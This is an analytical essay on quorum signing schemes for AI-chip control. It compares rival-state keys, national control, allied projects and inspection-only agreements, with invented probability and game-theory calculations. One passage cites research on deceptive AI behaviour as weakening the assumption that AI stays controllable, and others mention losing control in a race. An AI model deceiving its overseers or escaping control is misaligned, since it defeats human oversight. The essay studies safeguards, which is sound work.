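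Only one of these proposals names the rival states, and it does not use keys. In principle, the two approaches would be easy to combine. Each chip could store an American and a Chinese public key and start a monitored run only after both countries had signed.

### Do rivals fail independently?

All these proposals assume that whatever corrupts one signatory will probably not corrupt its rival. They are meant to avoid correlated compromise, in which a single cause, such as one government's order or one software flaw, corrupts several signatories at once. A simple calculation shows how much rival signatories could help and when they would not.

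Suppose someone asks five signatories to approve an action that they ought to refuse. Each signatory has an independent 10 per cent chance of signing anyway, because of carelessness, a bribe or a stolen key. Each government also has a 5 per cent chance of compelling all its signatories to sign. These percentages are invented to make the comparison easy.

If no signatory is compelled and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of signing wrongly, a 3-of-5 quorum reduces the risk of a wrong authorisation from 10 per cent to 0.856 per cent. The chance that three particular signatories sign wrongly and the other two refuse is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081 per cent. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance of exactly three wrong signatures is 0.81 per cent. The chance of exactly four adds 0.045 per cent, and the chance of all five adds 0.001 per cent.

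If all five signatories are under one government, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it compels them and the action goes ahead. In the other 95 per cent of cases, the chance of misuse is 0.856 per cent. The total risk is 5 + 0.95 × 0.856, or 5.8 per cent. Requiring all five signatures reduces it only to 5.0 per cent, because a government that can compel three of its officials can usually compel five. The risk would still be 5 per cent if the officials never misused their signatures unless compelled.

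In the next example, Government A holds three of the keys and its rival, Government B, holds two. If the two governments decide independently, there is a 90.25 per cent chance that neither compels its signatories, a 4.75 per cent chance for each government that it alone does, and a 0.25 per cent chance that both do. The table gives the chance of misuse in each case under three rules.

| Who compels its signatories | How often | Any three of five | Any three, with at least one from each government | All five |
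|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0.856% | 0.775% | 0.001% |
| Only A, with three keys | 4.75% | 100% | 19% | 1% |
| Only B, with two keys | 4.75% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Overall** | | **7.1%** | **3.1%** | **0.3%** |

Most of the differences come from the second row, where A compels its three signatories. Those three are enough under the plain 3-of-5 rule. If the rule also requires a signature from each government, A needs at least one of B's two signatories to make a mistake, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If all five signatures are required, both must make a mistake, and the chance falls to 0.1², or 1 per cent. When only B compels its signatories, it needs at least one of A's three to make a mistake under either 3-of-5 rule, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. Each overall figure is the sum of the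 chances in its column, each weighted by how often that case arises.

Adding signatories from a rival state reduces the risk only if the rule requires signatures from more than one bloc. Under the plain rule, the risk rises from 5.8 per cent with one government to 7.1 per cent with two, because A can still act alone and B becomes a second possible source of pressure. Requiring at least one signature from each government, with the same five keys, reduces the risk to 3.1 per cent.

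A high enough quorum has this effect automatically. Since A has three keys, any four signatures must include at least one of B's, and the overall risk under 4-of-5 is 1.3 per cent. In general, the quorum must be larger than the number of keys the largest bloc holds. Requiring all five signatures is safer still in this calculation, but it lets any one signatory block a harmless action.

A chip that counts separate signatures can easily apply a cross-bloc rule. The guarantee processor keeps a list of each bloc's signatories and accepts a file only if it counts enough signatures in total and at least one from each list. FROST hides who signed, so using it would require a separate shared key for each bloc.

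Governments may try to get around the rule by presenting one bloc as several signatories. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which each state divides its votes among independent representatives, and expect that states would have an incentive to make the representatives vote together. It is safer to assume that all the keys in one country belong to one bloc, even if its constitution guarantees independent courts. Several keys per country still give some protection against carelessness and theft. With the same invented percentages, MIRI's arrangement of one approval from each of two countries would have a risk of 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent when all five signatories must agree.

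### What the calculation leaves out

The 0.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the two governments deciding independently. A single crisis could push both towards the same reckless decision, or they could collude. Suppose each still has a 5 per cent chance of compelling its signatories, but half the time that one does so, the other does too. The risk with all five signatures then rises to 2.5 per cent, about eight times as high. This is still half the risk under a single government, but the reduction comes entirely from cases where the rivals disagree.

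Bargaining could also weaken the check, even without secret collusion. Aarne and Petrie want a lagging state to be able to use its veto to obtain technology or a slower pace. This leverage makes the scheme attractive to weaker states, but a government that can trade its signature for technology may approve a training run that its own experts consider unsafe. Governments might also trade approvals for each other's dangerous projects.

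Rivals may also buy from the same suppliers. If all five signatories' signing devices had the same hidden flaw, a thief could forge every signature without any government's consent. A 1 per cent chance that someone exploited such a flaw would raise the risk with all five signatures from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. Aarne and Petrie address a similar problem in AI chips by suggesting that each chip could have two guarantee processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. They say this might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Signing devices could be designed and made separately in the same way, and this should be much cheaper because each government needs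 only a few.

The calculation also gives a foreign official the same 10 per cent chance of signing wrongly as a domestic one. A rival's officials might be more suspicious and catch more bad requests. They might also know less, because the data centre's owner would try to keep commercial and military secrets from them.

Finally, the two rivals might both want something that harms everyone else. They could approve surveillance systems for use against smaller countries, or agree to keep the most capable models for themselves. Both would sign willingly, so the cross-bloc rule would not stop them, and the calculation would not count such actions as misuse. MIRI's two-member council has no seat for the countries affected. Aarne and Petrie's idea of a shared key for a bloc of smaller states would give those countries a veto, but only if every signatory had to agree and the two great powers were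 willing to put that third key on the chips.

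## The case for national control, and for inspection without shared keys

Many people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic would still refuse to give a rival state a key. Some want one government or alliance to keep full authority over the most dangerous systems, because a hostile signatory could delay or betray it in a crisis. Others want rival states to prove to each other what their AI chips are doing, while each keeps sole control of its own chips.

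### One chain of command

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose plan for an American lead Buterin rejected, argues for national control in the chapter *IV. The Project* of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to make existing weapons obsolete, and predicts that the US government will have some form of AI project under way by 2027 or 2028. The AI companies might join cloud providers and the government in a joint venture, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Defense Department, so he doesn't think the government must nationalise them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also urged a national effort, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI with general, human-like abilities.

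Aschenbrenner argues for national control partly because he thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Elected governments already command forces that could do the same, but courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for centuries. He writes that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. A quorum of rival governments has no track record. After an accident, each of its five signatories could blame the other four, which a president with sole authority could not do.

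He also expects decisions to come very fast. Once AI systems do most AI research, he imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Officials might see ambiguous signs that the next model will be unsafe and consider delaying its training by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. One commander could decide that afternoon, but five governments might need weeks to agree, and China could be one of them.

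Rival signatories would make secrecy harder too. Signatories need a description of each training run before they can judge it, so a rival could learn a great deal even if it refused every request. Advocates of a government project already regard espionage as an emergency. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. This assessment is unproven, but the underlying worry is widely shared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

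In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner calls for data centres with no outside connection, guarded like the most secure military bases. He accepts that this would slow research, but argues that a country is better off working at 90 per cent of its former speed and keeping its discoveries than working at full speed and losing them all.

A rival's veto would be most dangerous when the project was for defence. Aschenbrenner wants to use early superintelligence to find countermeasures against hacking, engineered diseases and drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces. If China held a key, it could block the training of a system meant to stop a Chinese attack, or study the request for weaknesses and then approve it. Chinese officials would have reason to refuse, because a system that can find and repair flaws in American networks can probably find them in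 Chinese ones too.

### Two approvals inside one company

Under national control, a country can still require more than one person to approve an action. Aschenbrenner's list of security measures includes "multi-key signoff to run any code". A company could protect its model weights with a similar two-person rule. An engineer who wanted to copy the weights would file a request, and a colleague with separate credentials would review it. The storage system would release the file only after both had approved. A thief would then need two people's credentials, and a disgruntled employee could not take the weights alone.

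This would address a weakness in AI companies' security. Belfield reported in September 2024 that none had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

Requiring two employees to approve an action protects a company against its own staff, but it does little to stop management from endangering the public, because both employees answer to that management. If the chief executive orders them to release the weights and they comply, the system will count two valid approvals. A government project has the same limitation at a larger scale.

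### Allies with a voice but no vote

To address this concentration of authority, Belfield proposes a partnership in which the US government, other democracies and the leading companies would share the cost of training the largest models. His closest analogy is the programme to develop the F-35 fighter, which the United States leads and its partners support with money and parts. He notes that the programme became notorious for delays and overruns. The comparison is reasonable for financing, but an AI model, unlike a fighter jet, could help design its successor.

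He considers three ways for the partners to vote: by consensus, by simple majority, or in proportion to their contributions, roughly as the International Monetary Fund does. All three could end in gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others.

Allies could still protest or leave, and their departure would hurt because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea carry out essential steps in making advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would discourage reckless decisions and make it harder to keep a plan for a surprise attack secret. But the threat to leave works slowly, so an ally could use it to influence the next generation of chips but not to stop a training run due to start within days.

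Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. He does not score a project with rival signatories, and he rules out joint development with China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage.

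Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance, modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. Formally, this was a 2-of-2 quorum. The analogy is limited, because the agreement joined wartime allies, covered the use of a weapon rather than its development, and had no technical enforcement. It also shows the risk of relying on a promise to seek consent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada mostly handed over research and scientists, had no part in the decisions and could not get access to the bomb after the war. The United States could not have ignored Britain so easily if Britain had held a key, and would probably have refused such an arrangement for that reason.

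### Would a lead bring safety?

The argument for national control depends on the leader using its advantage well. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Belfield similarly expects a clear allied lead to relieve the pressure to cut corners.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* disputes this. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence and to act before the project succeeds. It also argues that a race makes people more likely to lose control of the systems, and that superintelligence may undermine the democracy it was built to defend. The first point is the hardest for Aschenbrenner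 to answer because it follows from his own claim about military power, and his best reply is that China would race anyway.

Secrecy can also mislead the government that imposes it. Belfield argues that secrecy contributed to several Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", because fewer people could check the facts.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach also points out that the proposed government takeover assumes AI will remain controllable, an assumption that research on deceptive AI behaviour has weakened. A slow political response suggests that a government may not be ready to take responsibility when the danger arrives, though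 it does not prove that national control would work badly.

### Proof instead of permission

A government could keep its own chain of command and still let rivals check what it does. Belfield's plan ends with the allied project offering adversaries the kind of monitoring that the United States and Russia accepted under the START nuclear treaties. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, goes further in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He argues for a verified deal in which the United States and China slow down, become radically transparent and spread the technology widely.

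*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how such a deal could work with flexHEG chips. In a verification-based agreement, states would accept common limits and put guarantee processors on a large share of their AI chips. The owner of a data centre could then start a training run without any foreign signature. During the run, the processors would sign statements about how much computation it had used and whether the model had passed the agreed tests, and other governments would check those signatures. The chips would report violations without blocking the computation. If a state broke the limits or stopped providing proof, the others could impose penalties or abandon the limits themselves.

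Belfield mentions a simpler check that reveals less. Auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

Without a shared key, states need no quorum and cannot exploit a veto, but they also cannot switch off the chips of a state that cheats. A government could then claim to have lost some chips, which would explain why they no longer sent proof, and secretly use them. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". Operating licences would help, because the other states could verifiably refuse to renew them for the missing chips. With inspection alone, those states would have to find the building where the chips were running.

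The alternative is a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips themselves enforce the limits and only a quorum can change them. No state can then free its chips by announcing that it has left. Aarne and Petrie, who designed the signing procedure for these rulesets, still think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. Rulesets make cheating harder, but a state that secretly learned to break the rules on its own chips would gain more from it, because its rivals' chips would still obey them. The rivals might need months to remove the restrictions, and the cheating state would build up a lead in that time. Under a verification-based agreement, they could abandon the limits as soon as they discovered the cheating.

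Aarne and Petrie see two situations that would favour binding rules. The first is the collapse of a verification-based agreement. Every state would then have large numbers of unrestricted chips that it could immediately use for work the agreement had forbidden, and the resulting race could be very dangerous. The second is one where a state could gain a decisive advantage through a short burst of cheating, before anyone could respond. With nearly continuous monitoring, the cheating might have to succeed within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

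### What cheating is worth

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. The expected value of defecting first is

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

where U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first to defect goes on to win. The agreement holds as long as the result is below 1.

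Suppose a government values keeping the agreement at 1 and victory at 1.5, and thinks that defecting first would give it a 75 per cent chance of winning. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe, so the agreement holds only if the government puts that risk above about 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie instead assume a risk of 10 per cent, at which the agreement holds if the first to defect has less than about a 74 per cent chance of winning.

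The table shows the risk of catastrophe that a government must perceive for the agreement to hold, according to the same formula.

| Value of winning | First defector has a 50% chance of winning | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Holds at any risk | Above 11% | Above 26% |
| 2 | Above 0% | Above 33% | Above 44% |
| 4 | Above 50% | Above 67% | Above 72% |

The columns show why fast detection matters. If rivals can respond at once, the first to defect has little more than an even chance of winning, and an agreement between governments that value victory at 1.5 holds easily. If the defector has months before anyone responds, the same governments must fear a race much more for the agreement to hold.

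The value of winning matters even more, and nobody can measure it. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might value victory at between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would value it at about 1. They base the 10 per cent risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they reason that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that. But the model depends on the risk perceived by the few people who would decide whether to defect, and they may not have read the survey.

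The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than extinction. Most governments would disagree, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the assumption makes defection look less attractive than it is. If a government values defeat at 0.3 instead of 0, the 11 per cent threshold rises to about 17 per cent.

Aschenbrenner would probably object more strongly to another assumption, that the risk of catastrophe is the same however large the winner's lead. A government that values victory at 1.5, expects a 75 per cent chance of winning, and puts the risk of catastrophe in a close race at 20 per cent keeps the agreement, because defecting is worth only 0.90. If it believes that a long lead would let it work carefully and reduce the risk to 5 per cent, defecting is worth 1.07, so it defects. Much of the dispute between national control and inspection is about whether that belief is right.

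Suspicion can break an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep. With the risk at 20 per cent, a government that keeps its word while its rival defects gets only 0.30. If both defect at once and have equal chances, each gets 0.60. A government should therefore defect if it thinks its rival is more than 25 per cent likely to be about to defect. At exactly 25 per cent, both choices are worth 0.825. Inspection reduces both this suspicion and the advantage of moving first.

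Getting the leading state to join an agreement is harder than keeping it in. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement and values victory at 1.5 times an equal deal, it will prefer the equal deal only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. At a 10 per cent risk, these would have to make the agreement worth at least 8 per cent more to the leader than an equal deal.

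### Who controls the switch?

A switch for the world's AI chips would be a tempting target. A quorum would stop one government from using it alone, but not several governments acting together. Aarne and Petrie accept that a global regime for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse".

They would limit the technology to specialised AI chips and keep it out of personal devices. This is a strong protection, because nobody can use the system to switch off a phone that lacks a guarantee processor. They also suggest that governments write limits on the technology's purpose into national laws or constitutions. This protection is weaker, because a government that wants to abuse the system may be able to change its laws.

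Other protections would go into the chips. Rule changes could require the consent of many states, and a baseline ruleset could protect a minimum amount of computing from all of them. Existing rules could also restrict future ones. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise ban on rules that favour particular states, but they describe a "ratchet" that would be easier to build, which would only let rules become more permissive. It would prevent later governments from tightening control, even in response to an unforeseen danger.

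Their broadest reply is that governments convinced AI was as dangerous as nuclear technology would impose some form of control anyway, and flexHEG could make that control more private, transparent and international. This is persuasive only if flexHEG replaces cruder controls, and governments might add it to them instead.

Verification avoids much of the problem because it gives governments no new power to stop anyone's chips. The user knows what each proof will reveal and can refuse to provide it, although a state that refused might face sanctions. The problem remains under national control. Belfield concedes that his allied project could reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to one, and says it would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

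States could also avoid a shared switch by each keeping its own means of halting the others. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lays out the reasoning that China would sabotage an American project to avoid being disempowered, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Some people offer this as a prediction, while others think it also describes the safest likely path, with both countries advancing slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage.

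No institution could take control of every state's hackers and missiles, which would work even against a government that had broken the locks on its chips. But a state must discover a project before it can sabotage it, and it might attack a harmless one by mistake. Weaker countries would have few means of stopping anyone. Refusing to sign would be a much safer way to halt a training run than attacking the data centre, provided the chips could not continue the run without the signature.

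### Where the views part

The disagreement turns on five practical questions.

- Deadlock: would signatories block or delay actions that ought to go ahead? Supporters of national control fear a rival that stalls during an emergency. Supporters of shared keys think that a needless delay usually costs less than a reckless training run. Under inspection alone, nobody waits for permission.
- Custody: can several governments keep their keys for years without losing them or letting them be stolen? A quorum gives a thief more places to rob before an attack succeeds, but it also creates more places where a key can disappear.
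- Informed signing: can a foreign official learn enough about a training run to recognise a dangerous one, without learning enough to copy it?
- Hardware: will the chips obey the signatures when the state that physically holds them wants otherwise? Inspection has a similar weakness, because a compromised chip could sign false statements. National control depends least on the answer at home, but any limits it imposes abroad would still need checking.
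- Political pressure: would a government stay in the arrangement once it was losing, or once it was about to win? Shared keys should make leaving slower. Inspection relies on the fear of what the others would do next.

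## How many signatures: misuse against deadlock

Signatories can approve an action they should have refused, or block one they should have approved. A higher quorum makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so designers have to consider deadlock as well as misuse when they set the number.

### Counting refusals

An action that needs k of n signatures can still go ahead if n − k signatories refuse, because exactly k are left. One more refusal stops it, so blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals.

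A major state needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block new rules on its own, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie write in their report on flexHEG and international security. Under 3-of-5, their formula gives two votes, but the other three could still pass the change. Under 5-of-5, it gives zero, so a state with no votes would have a veto. Their wider argument still holds despite the error, but the others could overrule a government that had bargained for two votes out of five, thinking this gave it a veto.

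A signature can be missing because an office is closed for a holiday, a minister is on a plane or a signing device has broken. A lost key has the same effect as a permanent absence. If each of five signatories independently fails to sign 10 per cent of the time, a harmless request under a 3-of-5 rule fails only when at least three are missing at once, which happens 0.9 per cent of the time. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the request fails whenever anyone is missing, which happens 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

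Deliberate refusals do more damage, because one government can withhold several signatures together. Suppose Government A has three of the keys and its rival, Government B, has two, and each government independently refuses a harmless request 20 per cent of the time for political reasons. Any rule that needs both governments fails at least 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8²), even if no official misses a deadline. The table also accounts for absences, and all the percentages are invented.

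| Rule | Fails through absences alone | Fails through absences and political refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 24.9% |
| Any three, with at least one from each government | 1.6% | 37.0% |
| Any four of five | 8.1% | 41.2% |
| All five | 41.0% | 62.2% |

Most of the deadlock risk added by including a rival comes from giving it a veto at all. Once the rule requires both governments to sign, going from three signatures to four adds only about four percentage points to the failure rate. Going from four to five adds 21, nearly all of it from absences. Governments can reduce absences by appointing deputies, but deputies can't prevent a government from refusing to sign. If each signatory were missing only 1 per cent of the time, the all-five rule would fail 39 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 36 per cent caused by political refusals alone.

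### Weighing the two mistakes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where any one of several decision-makers can adopt it. The hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the comparison to committees that need k approvals from n members. The best k depends on how common bad projects are, how well the members can recognise them and how serious each kind of mistake is.

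Their reasoning also applies to signatories. Suppose each of five signatories approves 90 per cent of good requests and 10 per cent of bad ones. Each approval is then nine times as likely if the request is good, and each refusal is nine times as likely if it is bad. With three approvals and two refusals, two of the approvals cancel the refusals, and the third favours the request by 9 to 1. Four approvals and one refusal favour it by 9³, or 729 to 1.

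Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. If one request in ten is bad, good requests outnumber bad ones nine to one. If a wrong approval also does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the evidence must favour the request by more than 1,000 ÷ 9, or about 111 to 1. Reaching that level takes at least four approvals.

| Harm of a wrong approval, compared with a wrong refusal | Evidence needed in favour | Signatures needed out of five |
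|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.011 to 1 | 2 |
| 50 times | 5.6 to 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 111 to 1 | 4 |
| 100,000 times | 11,111 to 1 | 5 |

This assumes that signatories make their mistakes independently and refuse only because they think a request is dangerous. A rival that refuses because it wants a trade concession reveals nothing about the danger. If most refusals are like this, a higher quorum adds delay without improving judgement much.

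A low quorum also makes it easier for signatories to authorise a harmful action by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider groups in which any member can act alone, such as scientists who could each publish a dangerous discovery about a virus. Even if every member means well, the one who most overestimates the benefits will act for all of them. If each of five members has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful action as good, there is a 41 per cent chance that somebody takes it. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that members hold back more than their own judgement suggests, in deference to what the group would decide.

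A quorum makes this advice binding. But if every signatory has a veto, the curse works in reverse, and the one who most overestimates the danger decides for everyone. So if all five must sign and each wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the time, the group wrongly refuses the same 41 per cent of the time.

### Different acts, different quorums

For most training runs, a wrong refusal does fairly little harm, because the developer can submit the request again. Nobody can undo the release of unencrypted model weights, which is a reason to require the highest quorum for it.

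An urgent security patch is a much harder case. Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets owners switch off the guarantee processor's checks. Signatories need to read the patch before they sign it, and anyone who compares it with the old software can work out where the flaw is. While the patch waits for a fifth signature, somebody could exploit the flaw, including a signatory. Requiring only three signatures for repairs could shorten the wait, but a supposed repair could contain a back door, and a chip can't distinguish the two from the code. A lower quorum is safest for changes that a chip can check mechanically, such as changing a number within limits that all the signatories have already accepted.

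Refusing defensive work can also do harm. A government whose hospitals are under cyberattack may want to use a powerful model to find the holes in their networks that afternoon, and the attacker may be one of the signatories. The government could get approval in advance for a particular model, on particular chips, up to a fixed amount of computing. But it could misuse this standing permission in peacetime, and its rivals would want something in return for granting it.

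### When the rules run out

The flexHEG proposals include several ways to keep chips working when signatories disagree, and each creates a new opportunity for abuse. Aarne and Petrie propose that each ruleset last three months, though this might be one month at first, while bugs are likely, and longer once the software is stable.

An expiry date turns each renewal into a negotiation under threat. If the signatories don't agree in time, the chips lock, so a state that would suffer little from a shutdown can demand concessions from the rest. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly removed the lock from its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

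Aarne and Petrie would weaken this threat by requiring fewer signatures to extend the old rules than to pass new ones. If one signature is enough for an extension, no signatory can use a refusal to sign as leverage, but any of them can cheat. Suppose five governments learn of a new danger and all sign stricter rules. One of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and loads it into a few of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that stricter rules exist.

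If an extension needs a majority, a signatory that wants to cheat needs accomplices, but signatories can again withhold their signatures to force concessions. With three signatories, an extension takes two signatures, so any two can block it and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie observe that some people might welcome this leverage if it led to fairer sharing of AI's benefits or higher safety standards.

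Aarne and Petrie also suggest technical checks on secret extensions. Chips could prove to other governments which version of the rules they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each signatory could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. The numbering would not work as a check if the state had a second copy of the key.

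Chips could revert to a baseline ruleset when their current one expires. If the baseline allowed almost everything except frontier research, an expired ruleset would no longer be a disaster, and the signatories might not need an extension rule. States might even accept a quorum without a veto, because a state that lost a vote could let its rules lapse and carry on under the baseline.

A state could use the same escape route to avoid new restrictions. If the signatories discovered that something the baseline permits was dangerous, the state could decline to install the rule against it. The signatories will probably make such a discovery eventually, since better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computing. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions, and they doubt that any major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

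Making updates voluntary is the easiest way to end up with rules that become looser but never stricter, because owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom and ignore any that close a loophole.

Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet working after a major AI accident that convinced governments of the danger but left them unsure how far it extended. The first ruleset would ban all computing jobs above a moderate size, and the signatories would add exceptions for work they came to regard as safe. A deadlock would leave the strict rules in place. But the signatories could never withdraw an exception granted by mistake, so each exception would need a high quorum.

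### One refusal, or all of them

Buterin's weekly licence, described in *d/acc*, needs signatures from all three international bodies (a 3-of-3 rule), so every industrial AI chip stops if one body refuses. Aarne and Petrie instead suggest a default under which any one major state's signature keeps a chip running, which would be a 1-of-3 rule with three signatories.

Suppose each signatory has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising a real emergency and refusing to sign. Buterin's rule would then stop the chips in 99.9 per cent of emergencies, and the any-one rule in 73 per cent. If each signatory also has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or missing the deadline in an ordinary week, Buterin's rule would halt the chips about three times every two years, and the any-one rule about once in a million weeks.

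Even if each body missed only one week in a thousand, Buterin's rule would have a 14 per cent chance of causing an accidental worldwide halt in any year. The bodies could make this much less likely by signing a new licence every week and making each one last three weeks, so that one missed week would not cause a halt, but a deliberate pause would then take up to three weeks to begin.

The 73 per cent figure makes the any-one rule look stronger than it is, because it does not account for self-interest. A major state that wants to keep its own chips running can sign for them itself, so the rule could stop only a company or a small country that no major state was willing to support. The rule protects well against abuse, but it is almost useless for the worldwide pause that Buterin wants.

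A 2-of-3 rule does well on the same figures, stopping the chips in 97 per cent of emergencies and by accident about once in 65 years. But two allied signatories could still ignore a rival's warning and keep the chips running.

### The Security Council as a test

No group of states has tried any of these rules on AI chips. The closest test of how rival powers would use a veto is the United Nations Security Council, where they have been able to block one another's proposals for eighty years. The comparison is loose because Council members vote on texts they have negotiated, a permanent member can let a text pass by abstaining, and states can defy the result. Under a signing rule, a missing signature would count as a refusal, and the chips would enforce it.

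A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour from the fifteen members, and it fails if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. Any seven members can also defeat a resolution by withholding their votes, as the formula predicts (15 − 9 + 1 = 7).

In the League of Nations, any council member could block action, and the result was gridlock, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the UN Security Council. The UN's founders had seen this danger, and at the San Francisco conference in 1945 they limited the veto to the great powers, which would not have joined without one. When smaller states objected, the American senator Tom Connally tore up his copy of the draft charter to show them that the alternative was no charter at all. This supports Aarne and Petrie's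 expectation that every major state would insist on a veto over chip rules.

By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 264 draft resolutions and amendments. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them and the United States 94. Vetoes stopped 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years, and the seven they stopped in 2024 were the most since 1986. France and Britain, however, have not used their vetoes since December 1989, so a state that holds a veto won't necessarily use it often.

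Nobody can turn these counts into a failure rate like the 20 per cent assumed earlier, because they leave out the "pocket veto", where sponsors drop or rewrite a proposal because a permanent member has threatened to block it. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that such threats are very difficult to document, especially when they are only implied. A signing scheme would have the same gap in its records, because developers would not submit training runs they expected a rival to refuse.

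In October 2026, a veto helped prevent the Security Council from renewing the expiring mandate of its 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The United States proposed closing the mission at the end of April 2027 and replacing it with a political one that would favour Moroccan sovereignty, while Russia proposed a plain extension to October 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The American draft won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft won three votes, with one against and eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026).

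The mandate lapsed the next day, and the mission ended. Without the veto, the American draft's eleven votes would have kept it going for six more months, until the April end date the draft proposed. A majority extension of the flexHEG kind leaves the old rules unchanged, so it is closer to the Russian draft, which only three members voted for. Under the one-signature version, Russia could have extended the old mandate alone. Whether the deadlock was a mistake is disputed. Russia's delegate called his vote "a life-saving veto, so to speak", according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*.

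Deadlines have sometimes produced a deal. In July 2020 and July 2022, vetoes defeated UN Security Council drafts to keep cross-border aid flowing into Syria, but each time the council adopted a different text within four days. In July 2023, however, a veto stopped one draft, a rival Russian draft won only two votes, and no compromise followed, according to the voting record kept by The Procedure of the UN Security Council. If governments set chip rules to expire every three months, they would have to negotiate like this four times a year.

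Inspection without shared keys could face the same problem if the inspectors' mandate has to be renewed. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran, although eleven members supported it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). An AI inspectorate would be less exposed to such a veto if its mandate continued until a quorum voted to end it.

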